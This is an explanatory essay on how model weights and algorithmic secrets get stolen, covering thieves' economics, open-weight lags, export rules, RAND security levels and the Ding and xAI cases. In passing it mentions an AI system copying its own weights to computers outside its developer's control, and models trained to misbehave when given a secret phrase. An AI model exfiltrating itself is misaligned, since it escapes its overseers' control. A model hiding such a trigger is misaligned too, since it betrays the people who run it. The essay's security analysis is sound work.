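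The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that anyone in the world could get the open-weight model, so someone who wanted AI for a harmful purpose would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed model.

That is the same reasoning as A in the protection-period rule, but the legal text applied it less directly. Let N be the number of calculations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model needed a licence only if its training had used at least 10²⁶ or N calculations, whichever was larger. If open-weight models improved until N was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The text also specified that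 N should not fall as methods improved, so a company could count on an exempt model staying exempt.

The exemption made no difference at first, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have mattered only once better open-weight models pushed N above that threshold.

The legal test could exempt a model that was still worth stealing. It compared amounts of training computation, but the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that companies with secret methods could get more capable models from the same amount. So a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations might be better than the best open-weight model even when N was 3 × 10²⁶. The test also measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", so an open-weight model could catch up on average while remaining much worse at hacking. Kimi K3's weak hacking results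 show how this could happen.

The exemption didn't depend on defences either, though the bureau considered them elsewhere. It wanted advanced AI to spread in stages so that people would have time to understand and prepare for the risks of each generation. Its limits on chip exports to certain approved data-centre companies were meant to keep their computing clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. It also warned that a terrorist group with stolen weights could gain "permanent access" to all the model's capabilities. But if an equally capable open-weight model was coming anyway, a licence could only delay that access.

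A replacement could keep the exemption but grant it to a closed model only when an open-weight model equals it on private tests of each dangerous use, or when officials judge that defences have made the remaining difference unimportant. Those tests would cost more than counting calculations, and officials would have to repeat them as new open-weight models came out. The exemption would cover only export licences, so a company would still need to keep the old weights away from its newest ones.

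## How a short useful life changes a thief's reasons to steal weights

A thief who wants model weights has to hurry, because weights hidden for ten years would almost certainly be worse than the free models available by then. A plutonium thief doesn't face this pressure, since plutonium loses almost none of its value in that time.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that stolen weights are worth v a month to the thief at first, and that this monthly value falls in a straight line until it reaches zero after L months, when an equally good open-weight model comes out. A thief who uses them from the first day gets vL/2 in total, the area of a triangle with height v and base L. A thief who starts d months later gets a smaller triangle with base L − d. Its height is smaller in the same proportion, so

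share left = ((L − d) / L)²

Because of the square, even short delays are expensive:

| Delay before use (d) | Useful life of 4 months | 7 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 73% | 92% |
| 2 months | 25% | 51% | 84% |
| 3 months | 6% | 33% | 77% |
| 6 months | 0% | 2% | 56% |

The straight-line decline is a guess, and it fits some uses better than others. It is reasonable for somebody selling access to the model, who would lose customers gradually as better models appeared. Somebody planning a biological attack might find the model just as useful until the day an open-weight model matched it. The share left would then be (L − d)/L, which for a four-month life is 75% after a one-month delay and 25% after three months. Delay would lose the thief less value than under a straight-line decline, but each month would still lose some.

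The delay starts when the developer finishes training, so preparation before then doesn't add to it. The SolarWinds hackers spent months testing their software inside SolarWinds' own network before they targeted any customers, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. A thief of weights could be equally patient about getting in. The weights lose value while the thief then copies the file, gets it to run or looks for a buyer.

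Copying alone could use up much of a model's useful life. If a thief took two months to copy a model with a four-month life, going slowly to avoid notice, only 25% of its value would be left at the end. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps the owner even if nobody ever spots the leak.

### When a theft stops being worth its cost

Let V be what the weights would be worth if the thief used them from the first day, p the chance that the theft succeeds, and C the cost of trying. In purely financial terms, the theft is worth attempting if

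p × V × ((L − d) / L)² > C

RAND's rough spending limit for a standard operation by a leading state hacking group is $10 million. In an invented example, an operation costing that much has a one in four chance of stealing weights worth $100 million, with a useful life of four months. The expected return is about $14 million if the thief has the model running within a month, but only about $6 million if it takes two months, which is less than the operation costs.

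The top-priority state operations that RAND describes can cost $1 billion. At the same odds and with a one-month delay, the stolen weights would have to be worth about $7 billion to justify that. It is hard to see how anyone could make that much in four months by selling access to a stolen model, so such an operation makes sense only for a government that expects a large military or economic advantage. Governments don't really decide by this kind of calculation, but they do have to weigh a theft against the many other uses for their limited number of skilled hackers.

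A plutonium thief can wait years for a dishonest guard or a careless shipment, which makes the theft cheaper and more likely to succeed. A thief of weights can't wait long, so attackers who already have their tools have an advantage. Nevo pointed out that China requires researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A state with a stock of unpublished flaws could start an attack as soon as a new model existed, while a criminal gang without one might spend the model's whole useful life looking for a way in.

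### Fewer reasons to resell

Delay hurts resellers most, because the buyer can't start using the model until after the sale. A smuggler can hold highly enriched uranium for years while looking for a customer. If a broker took three months to sell weights with a four-month life, they would have only 6% of their original value left, and the buyer would still have to get the model running.

The seller can also keep a copy of the file and sell it to other buyers. A buyer who wants an advantage over everyone else has no good way to check whether the seller has done this, so they would probably offer less.

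Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much on the market, and assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them. If he is right, the market is even weaker than it appears, because most of those countries have developers who will soon catch up. A country with no AI industry would gain more time, but might not have enough chips to benefit much.

Some thieves care less about how quickly weights lose their value. Banerjee mentions activists who might publish a stolen model because they believe AI should be free for everyone, and an AI system that copies its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control. The AI system wouldn't be trying to sell anything or stay ahead of a competitor, so an old copy would serve it about as well as a new one.

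### Stealing before release

A short useful life makes theft before release much more attractive. Suppose a company finishes a model and holds it back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the release. The useful life is then 11 months from the end of training. By the straight-line rule, someone who steals the weights as soon as training ends and has them running a month later gets 83% of the total value, while someone who steals them on release day and also needs a month gets 7%.

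Before the model's release, a thief may have abilities that nobody outside the company can buy, but afterward the thief's main advantage over a paying customer is freedom from the company's monitoring and refusals.

Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, but thinks the theft may be less worthwhile otherwise. That seems too dismissive of other uses. For example, someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have used it to break into companies.

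### Staying inside

A thief who can stay inside a company's network can gain much more than one who gets in once. Suppose the company finishes a model every four months, each with a four-month useful life. A single theft gives the thief 2v, since vL/2 is 2v when L is 4. Access for 24 months gives the thief six models and 12v, assuming the thief starts running each model as soon as its training ends.

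Plutonium is different because it keeps its value after it is stolen. A second theft gives the thief material for more bombs, but the first bomb stays useful without it.

The thief has to hide the theft to keep this kind of access. Banerjee notes that a company would probably tighten its security after discovering a theft, so attackers might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they got many. Selling the model or offering it to the public risks revealing the theft. Short-lived weights therefore suit intelligence agencies better than they suit criminals, because a government that uses the model privately avoids both that risk and the diplomatic trouble that would follow if the world found out.

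A thief can get lasting access by recruiting an employee, who may be able to copy next year's model as well as this year's. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how hard this is to prevent. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. The 98% is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes the employees act independently, but it shows why Nevo wants very few people to have that access.

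### The most a thief can gain

For a thief who is willing to use open-weight models, there is a limit to how much time a theft can save. The stolen file stops being useful when the thief could have built an equal model, or when somebody else gives one away. Measuring both lags from the model's release,

maximum gain = min(own lag, open-weight lag) + time held back before release

where own lag is how long after the release the thief would have taken to build an equal model. These examples assume an open-weight lag of six months:

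| Thief | Own lag | Time held back | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival developer | 3 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Country with weak developers | 24 months | 0 | 6 months |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Could never build one | 0 | 6 months |
| Strong rival developer | 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Criminal or terrorist group | Could never build one | 7 months | 13 months |

The further thieves are from building a frontier model themselves, the more time they gain by stealing one, up to the six months that open-weight models lag behind the frontier. A country two years behind gains the same six months as a group that could never train a model.

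The extra months are more useful to some thieves than to others. A terrorist group can do a lot of harm with one copy of a model, which it could run on rented chips for under $30 an hour. A country that wants to use the model throughout its economy needs a huge number of chips. The formula must also use the lag for the thief's purpose, such as hacking or biology.

Nevo's 2024 remark about "years of advantage" fit the models he had seen better than it fits those of 2026. A thief who stole GPT-4 as soon as training finished could have had it for about 23 months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its rough open-weight equivalent. The lag is now shorter, so a thief would get two years only if the company waited well over a year to release the model.

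The limit doesn't apply to a thief who can't or won't use open-weight models. A military might refuse to run a model from a rival country in case the developers had trained it to misbehave when given a secret phrase. Then only the military's own lag in developing models matters, and stealing a model it trusted more could save it two years or more.

### Why AI 2027 has only one theft of weights

AI 2027, the fictional scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies, uses similar reasoning. In the story, China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 from a leading American company but doesn't steal its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. A reader asked why a state with spies already inside the company would steal only one model.

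One of the people behind the scenario answered that the choice had been a toss-up. The company and the US government could quickly make a second theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would have gained it too little to justify the extra difficulty and time. In the formula, this short lag kept the maximum gain small.

Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and the company closes many of its fast internet connections so that copying it would take more than three months. By then China would have caught up with Agent-3 anyway.

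Limits on outgoing data slow a theft less when the file is smaller. If a thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size before copying it, a three-month theft would take about three weeks. Someone who had commented on the scenario before its release later became less optimistic about these limits, because developers were moving towards smaller models and thieves might be able to compress them more. This commenter guessed that China would have stolen the results of the later models' final training, and probably the full weights too.

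AI progress also speeds up enormously during 2027 in the scenario. Two or three months might then be worth far more than they are today, which would give China a stronger reason for a second theft.

### A stolen model that speeds up AI research

In the uses discussed so far, the thief stops gaining from the stolen model when an equally capable open-weight model is released. AI research is an exception because the thief can use the model to make discoveries that remain useful afterwards.

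Suppose the model makes the thief's research m times as fast for L months. The thief does mL months' worth of research in that time and would have done L months' worth anyway, so

research gained = (m − 1) × L

If a stolen model stays useful for four months, the thief gains four months of progress if it doubles the speed of research and 16 months if it makes research five times as fast. The factor of five is an illustration, not a measurement, from Banerjee's example of another country stealing a future model that OpenAI uses only internally.

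Delay still reduces the thief's gain here, because the thief has only L − d months left to work in. At five times the normal speed, a one-month delay cuts the gain from 16 months to 12, and a three-month delay cuts it to four.

Over those four months, an owner working at five times the normal speed would do 20 months of research, while a rival without the model would do four. By stealing the model, the rival could avoid falling another 16 months behind, if it had the people and chips to work as fast. It wouldn't necessarily overtake the owner, who can use the same model in the same way.

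Aschenbrenner's main worry in Situational Awareness was an extreme version of this, in which China steals such a model just before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems make AI progress far faster than ever before. He thought China could then immediately start its own intelligence explosion and eliminate the American lead, even if it had been far behind.

He also worried that losing the lead would make AI development less safe. With a lead of one or two years, the Americans could slow down at dangerous moments and check that their systems were under control, but with only one or two months, he expected both countries to race and skip precautions. So a theft could do great harm even if the United States still finished first.

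Whether progress would keep accelerating like this depends on how long each generation of models takes to produce the next. If the first takes four months and every later generation takes just as long, five generations take 20 months. If each takes 20% less time than the one before because the models are getting better at research, five take about 13 months. If each takes 25% longer than the one before because the easy discoveries have been made, five take about 33 months.

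In the 80% case, the fourth and fifth generations together take less than four months. An open-weight lag of four months would then put the free models two generations behind, compared with one at the start. A short useful life is therefore poor protection against this kind of theft, because each month with the stolen model is worth more as research speeds up.

Developers also have good reasons to keep a model like this for their own use, and may be less willing to publish one that is equally capable. Both would lengthen the model's useful life. The model that would help a rival's research most could easily go a long time without a free equivalent.

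### Whether the thief could use it

A model can only speed up the parts of research that it does. Let a be the share of the work that AI takes over and s how many times faster it does that part. Then

m = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole is only about 1.8 times as fast. To make it five times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work, even if it did that part instantly. The rest might be waiting for experiments to finish, and experiments need chips as well as ideas.

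In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said a shortage of chips was holding China back. He wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years.

OpenAI, by contrast, planned to run an automated research "intern" later in 2026 on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. Suppose DeepSeek stole a model that made OpenAI's research five times as fast, which adds four months' worth of work to each month. If DeepSeek could run an eighth as many copies and got an eighth of the benefit, it would add half a month's worth of work to each month. Over a four-month useful life, DeepSeek would gain two months of research, compared with 16 for OpenAI.

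This estimate is rough. The first copies of a model probably help more than the last ones, so DeepSeek might get more than an eighth of the benefit. But it would also need some of its chips for experiments and serving customers.

The shortage also makes theft more tempting, because it makes a stolen model more valuable for almost everything except research, where the model becomes harder to use. Liang needed those 200,000 chips to train a frontier model, and a thief skips the training. A company that can't get enough chips may be unable to train such a model itself, even if it has the money.

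A determined government could also get around some of the shortage. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies, so Liang's 200,000 would be just over a quarter of them. The government could order Huawei to send the chips to one project if it thought an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Chinese companies have other sources too. A senior American official said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Transformer and Liang may both have had reason to overstate the shortage, since Transformer openly supports tighter export controls and Liang was explaining to investors why his company was behind. But the shortage seems real enough to rule out the simplest version of Aschenbrenner's story, in which the weights are all China needs.

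### What thieves have gone after so far

In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly, but had seen many attempts by private companies and researchers to copy models by querying them.

The group's next reports showed that attackers were more interested in stealing AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covered cases from the second quarter of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported that spies and extortionists were increasingly going after private AI models and research, including those held outside AI companies by hospitals, government bodies and military organisations. One Chinese state group, for example, was trying to steal AI research from academic, medical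 and military institutions in North America.

In one case, thieves took drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid a ransom. In another, they stole source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, as Mitchell reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026). Extortion suits weights with a short useful life because the thief can send the owner a demand the same day, without having to run the model or find a buyer.

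A specialised model may also keep its value longer than a frontier model. If a healthcare company trained it on private patient or drug data, others may never publish one as good. The time open-weight models take to catch up in general ability is therefore a poor guide to how long such a model is worth stealing.

Many thieves steal access to AI services instead of weights. Mitchell reports that average prices on criminal markets for accounts with Gemini, Claude and some AI coding tools more than doubled during 2026. A stolen account has a clear advantage over stolen weights because the company keeps updating the model, so the buyer gets the newest version until somebody notices and closes the account. The disadvantage is that the company can watch what the buyer does.

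Other thieves want computing power. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found China-linked hackers running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into. This let them use the victims' chips and made them harder to monitor. In another break-in, the intruder turned on the victim's AI services and requested a higher quota of graphics chips. These thieves seem to have found chips harder to get than models.

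In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and training their own models on the outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. CNN reported that China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded.

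If the agencies are right, distillation shortens the companies' lag, which lowers the most they could gain by stealing weights. It also lets them gain something from every new American model without a break-in. But it doesn't work on models that outsiders can't use, so unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing.

None of these reports confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a current frontier model, though Google has warned that "model weights" are among hackers' high-value targets for espionage and extortion, according to CNN. The developers of LLaMA and Mistral had shared those models with outsiders before they leaked, and Nevo didn't consider the LLaMA leak a major security event.

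Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. This is one person's belief, and even if he is right, the spies may not have taken any weights. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device hidden in a conference room, but not with stealing trade secrets, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

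No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that wanted to keep its access would have good reason to stay quiet. If a thief copied a model and went unnoticed for as long as the SolarWinds hackers did, the owner might not discover the theft until an equally good model was free to download.

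## Whether thieves turn to algorithmic secrets instead

If a stolen model is worth having for only a few months, a thief might do better to steal the methods its developer used and build new models with them. This depends on how long the methods stay valuable, who can use them, and how hard they are to steal compared with weights.

### What counts as an algorithmic secret

In their RAND report of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exclude weights, raw data and anything already public, and divide the rest by when a developer uses it:

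| When the developer uses it | Examples | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the main training | Model designs, ways of cleaning data, rules for predicting how a bigger model will perform | A huge number of chips and an experienced team |
| After the main training | Learning from human feedback, cheap ways of retraining a model | A finished model and far fewer chips |
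| When the model runs | Compression, prompting techniques, software that helps a model work through long tasks | A finished model and enough chips to run it |

RAND's team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each defence would work. Most were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research. The report is therefore better evidence about how people might steal secrets than about what the secrets are worth, which the team didn't try to estimate.

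Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some secrets are more valuable strategically than any single model, because a stolen method can improve many models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a model that merely continues text into a helpful assistant. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from the model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Someone who stole this technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

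In practice, that thief would have had to wait a long time to use the secret. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. Nobody had a large language model worth improving with it then, and by the time anybody did, the paper was already public.

RAND's team also claims that the thief's advantage would have "compounded" with every generation of models, which seems too strong. If a method cuts the computing needed to train a model by 20%, it can save 20% on the next model too, but the thief would need new methods to get further ahead.

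### The argument for a switch

The argument that a short useful life turns thieves towards methods goes like this:

1. Stolen weights soon go out of date.
2. Stolen methods can improve later models too.
3. So a thief who plans ahead will prefer to steal methods.

The first premise is roughly true for a company or country that wants to compete at the frontier. It is much less true for somebody who wants a model for a biological attack, and that person probably couldn't train a frontier model. So the argument applies mainly to thieves who already develop AI or could start.

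Even for them, the two premises aren't enough to support the conclusion. The methods must also stay valuable for longer than the weights, and the thief must be able to use them and have some reason not to steal both.

### Whether to guard secrets or weights first

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets need top security "years before" model weights do. He thought American companies were already developing the methods for the far more powerful models he expected a few years later, so a spy could steal those methods before the models existed.

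This argument is separate from the one about weights going out of date. It would be just as strong if weights kept their value forever, because it depends only on developers discovering the methods before they train the model.

Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping the secrets could be worth as much to American companies as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better methods make training about 3.2 times as efficient each year, or 10 times every two years. A lead of t years in methods is then worth

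computing advantage = 10^(t/2)

| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in computing |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore requires a lead of two to four years. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, and some of that lag probably comes from having fewer chips. By this formula, the leading companies' secrets are worth at most about a doubling of computing power, although the companies may have methods that they haven't used in a released model. Aschenbrenner also expected some gains from methods that the formula leaves out.

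He predicted that American companies would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. They haven't pulled far ahead, and it is hard to tell why. The secrets may have leaked, or rivals may have found similar methods themselves or learned from the American models' outputs.

Guarding weights first can also make sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. In RAND's framework, a company that wants to protect its secrets must first have suitable security for its weights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. Dean expects companies to secure weights before secrets, mainly because a file on a few servers is easier to guard than ideas that a thousand employees may know.

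Whether a company should protect its weights or its algorithmic secrets first depends on the likely thief. A terrorist group could do much more with a finished model than with even the best training recipe, so a company worried about terrorists should start with the weights. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about China, which has the researchers to use a recipe.

### How long secrets stay valuable

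An algorithmic secret's shelf life is how long it stays valuable until something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can range from weeks to years, so some secrets may hold their value longer than a frontier model's weights and others for less time.

Like a file, a method doesn't wear out, but it loses its value as a secret once someone publishes it. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's large language models, in 2017, and nearly all the leading models still use some version of it nine years later.

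Competition shortens shelf life because more people are looking for the same thing. Suppose that each of n rivals has a chance q of discovering a method in any given month. If they work independently, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is

(1 − q)^(nt)

If q is 3%, the secret has a 69% chance of lasting a year against one rival and a 16% chance against five. The real odds may be worse for the owner, because rivals read the same papers and try similar ideas.

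A company sometimes gives away the most important part of a secret by releasing a product. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and RAND's team uses reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders easily notice and copy. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, along with its weights and a paper on its training methods. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, so DeepSeek's discovery may not have been fully independent. Either way, a thief who stole OpenAI's method on the day o1 came out would have had about four months before a similar one was published, which is no longer than a typical open-weight lag.

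Other tricks leave no visible trace in a finished model. A better way of choosing training data, for instance, could stay secret for years if nobody who knows about it talks or leaves.

A company has less need to steal secrets if it can legally hire the people who know them. California doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, and researchers who change jobs still remember what worked and what didn't. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese company offering $100 million to somebody with all the secrets in their head. A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of that size.

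If another company discovers the secret and also keeps quiet, the thief still knows something that most competitors don't. This advantage lasts until the thief would have found the method independently, somebody publishes it, or a better method replaces it.

Turning a stolen method into a model also takes time. If the method has a shelf life of S months and the thief needs b months to train a model with it, the thief has S − b months to use that model before the advantage is gone. Stolen weights with a useful life of six months give the thief five months of use after a one-month delay. To give the thief the same five months, a method that takes four months to turn into a model needs a shelf life of at least nine months. A method that takes one month, such as a cheap improvement made after the main training, needs at least six.

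Even then, the comparison overstates the method's value. A frontier model combines the results of all the methods, data and computing its developer used, while a single stolen method may only make the thief's own model a bit better or cheaper. So the second premise is true of some methods, but a thief who plans ahead might still reasonably prefer the weights.

### Chips, data and skilled people

A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone who can't carry it out. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million worth of computing. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who thought the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief with DeepSeek's recipe could have skipped many of the experiments, but would still have needed the data and chips for the final run, and engineers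 who could fix it when something went wrong.

A shortage of chips can make methods more worth stealing, as long as the thief has enough chips to train something. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model is as good as doubling the number of chips. An American company could buy more chips instead, but a Chinese company under export controls may not be able to. This gives the Chinese company a good reason to steal methods, even if stolen weights kept their value for as long as plutonium does.

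Methods from the lower two rows of the first table need fewer resources. A small group could download a free open-weight model and use a stolen technique to make it better at tasks such as finding software flaws. RAND's team thinks these methods may therefore deserve particular attention. Free models are getting better, so this kind of theft will probably become more useful.

A thief without the resources to use a secret could sell it to someone who has them. But the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and afterwards has no need to pay. A seller can demonstrate stolen weights by letting the buyer ask the model some questions, but a training method is much harder to demonstrate without revealing it.

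### Why a thief might take both

A thief may not have to choose between weights and algorithmic secrets, which weakens the argument for a switch. Dean assumed in 2025 that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with the weights, and that about 1,000 had fairly broad access to its methods. Many were presumably the same people, so a spy who recruited one of them might get both.

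Weights and methods are also more useful together. The developer's code makes a stolen model easier to run, and the developer's training methods make it easier to improve. The model gives the thief an example of a successful result. Aschenbrenner doubted the value of stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe", which suggests he would have worried more about someone who had both.

One good reason to take only the methods is that copying terabytes of weights is more likely to set off an alarm, which might lead the company to the spy. A patient intelligence agency could collect methods every month and leave the weights alone until the company trained a model worth the risk of getting caught.

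### Secrets are easier to steal

Dean compares stealing two terabytes of weights a month with stealing one kilobyte of secrets. He puts the difference at around a million times, but his figures give two billion. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, which a person could memorise.

A thief might not need sophisticated hacking. Dean thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner or a targeted phishing email might be enough. Aschenbrenner claimed that people discussed secrets at San Francisco parties and that anybody could look through the office windows. RAND's experts were most worried about spies who try to get secrets from people, and about employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or conference talks. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or former employees.

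So thieves may prefer methods simply because they are easier to steal. Nuclear history supports this explanation, because spies went after methods there too, even though plutonium lasts for thousands of years. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was closely based on it. Fuchs could carry the design in his head, which was easier than smuggling several kilograms of plutonium out of Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium, much as a thief of AI methods still needs chips.

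Another spy stole the methods for making the material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan with designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235. His network later sold the technology to Iran, which was still using machines based on one of those designs in 2025. The designs stayed useful for 50 years, long after Urenco had built much better machines, because enriching uranium to a given level is a fixed goal. But a company trying to keep up with the AI frontier needs better methods every year.

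### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied over 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages included trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the computer systems that use them, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

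Ding meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In November 2023 Ding circulated a company document promoting experience with Google's computing platform, which included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

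The target was therefore the equipment for training and running models. The Justice Department didn't mention model weights. Some of the software might count as an algorithmic secret by RAND's definition, but the chip designs wouldn't, because RAND treats computing as a separate input.

Ding probably had reasons for choosing these files other than how quickly weights go out of date. He started copying them six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people thought of open-weight models as a substitute for the best closed ones. He also waited until December 2023 to download the files to his own computer, by which time he had had some of them for 19 months. He presumably thought they were still worth something, whereas a language model of that age would probably have been worth little.

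A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that there wasn't enough evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

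On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this didn't reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported that Ding also has to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

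Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision on espionage. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of those four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

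### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former employee in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The dispute was about source code and other confidential information behind xAI's chatbot, Grok. Source code can contain a company's methods in a form a competitor could use almost immediately, so it is closer to what RAND means by algorithmic insights than Ding's files are.

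Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for good in June 2026. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take xAI's secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). She also criticised xAI for equating questions about a recruit's past experience with obtaining trade secrets (Asan, *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, 2026). The decision was about OpenAI's role, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

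In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee who had allegedly hidden a recording device in a conference room. If the allegation is true, the target was probably information that people discuss aloud, such as methods or business plans, because a trillion weights are too many to read out in a meeting.

These few cases involve designs, code and conversations, but they don't show that thieves have given up on weights. Employees who copy files onto their own accounts leave evidence that can be used in court. An engineer who memorises a method leaves much less, and a foreign government's hacker who steals weights is unlikely to stand trial. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models show that people will take weights when they are easy to get.

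### What it costs to protect secrets

RAND's five levels for secrets match the same five kinds of attacker as its levels for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures such as these:

| Level | Some of the added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intruders, private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
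| 3 | Formal compartments, monitoring of employees' behaviour, no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Soundproof rooms, no wireless internet in secure areas, strict travel rules, employees report relationships | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | Networks cut off from the outside world, no remote work on secrets, living quarters on site | Security takes priority over convenience and getting work done |

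The central idea is to divide secrets into compartments so that no employee knows all of them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a serious problem for AI research because a person who works on training data may need to know about the model's design. A company can keep weights on a guarded server and let researchers use them in limited ways, but researchers have to know the ideas they are working on.

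The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2. At the higher levels, they agreed that the measures were expensive but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it. People from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded rooms were essential for defending against states, while some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it.

Dean measures the security of secrets by how much leaks each month. He takes the ten most useful kilobytes, or about 1,700 words, of a company's sensitive information from the last month. The company reaches a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attackers from getting more than one of those kilobytes.

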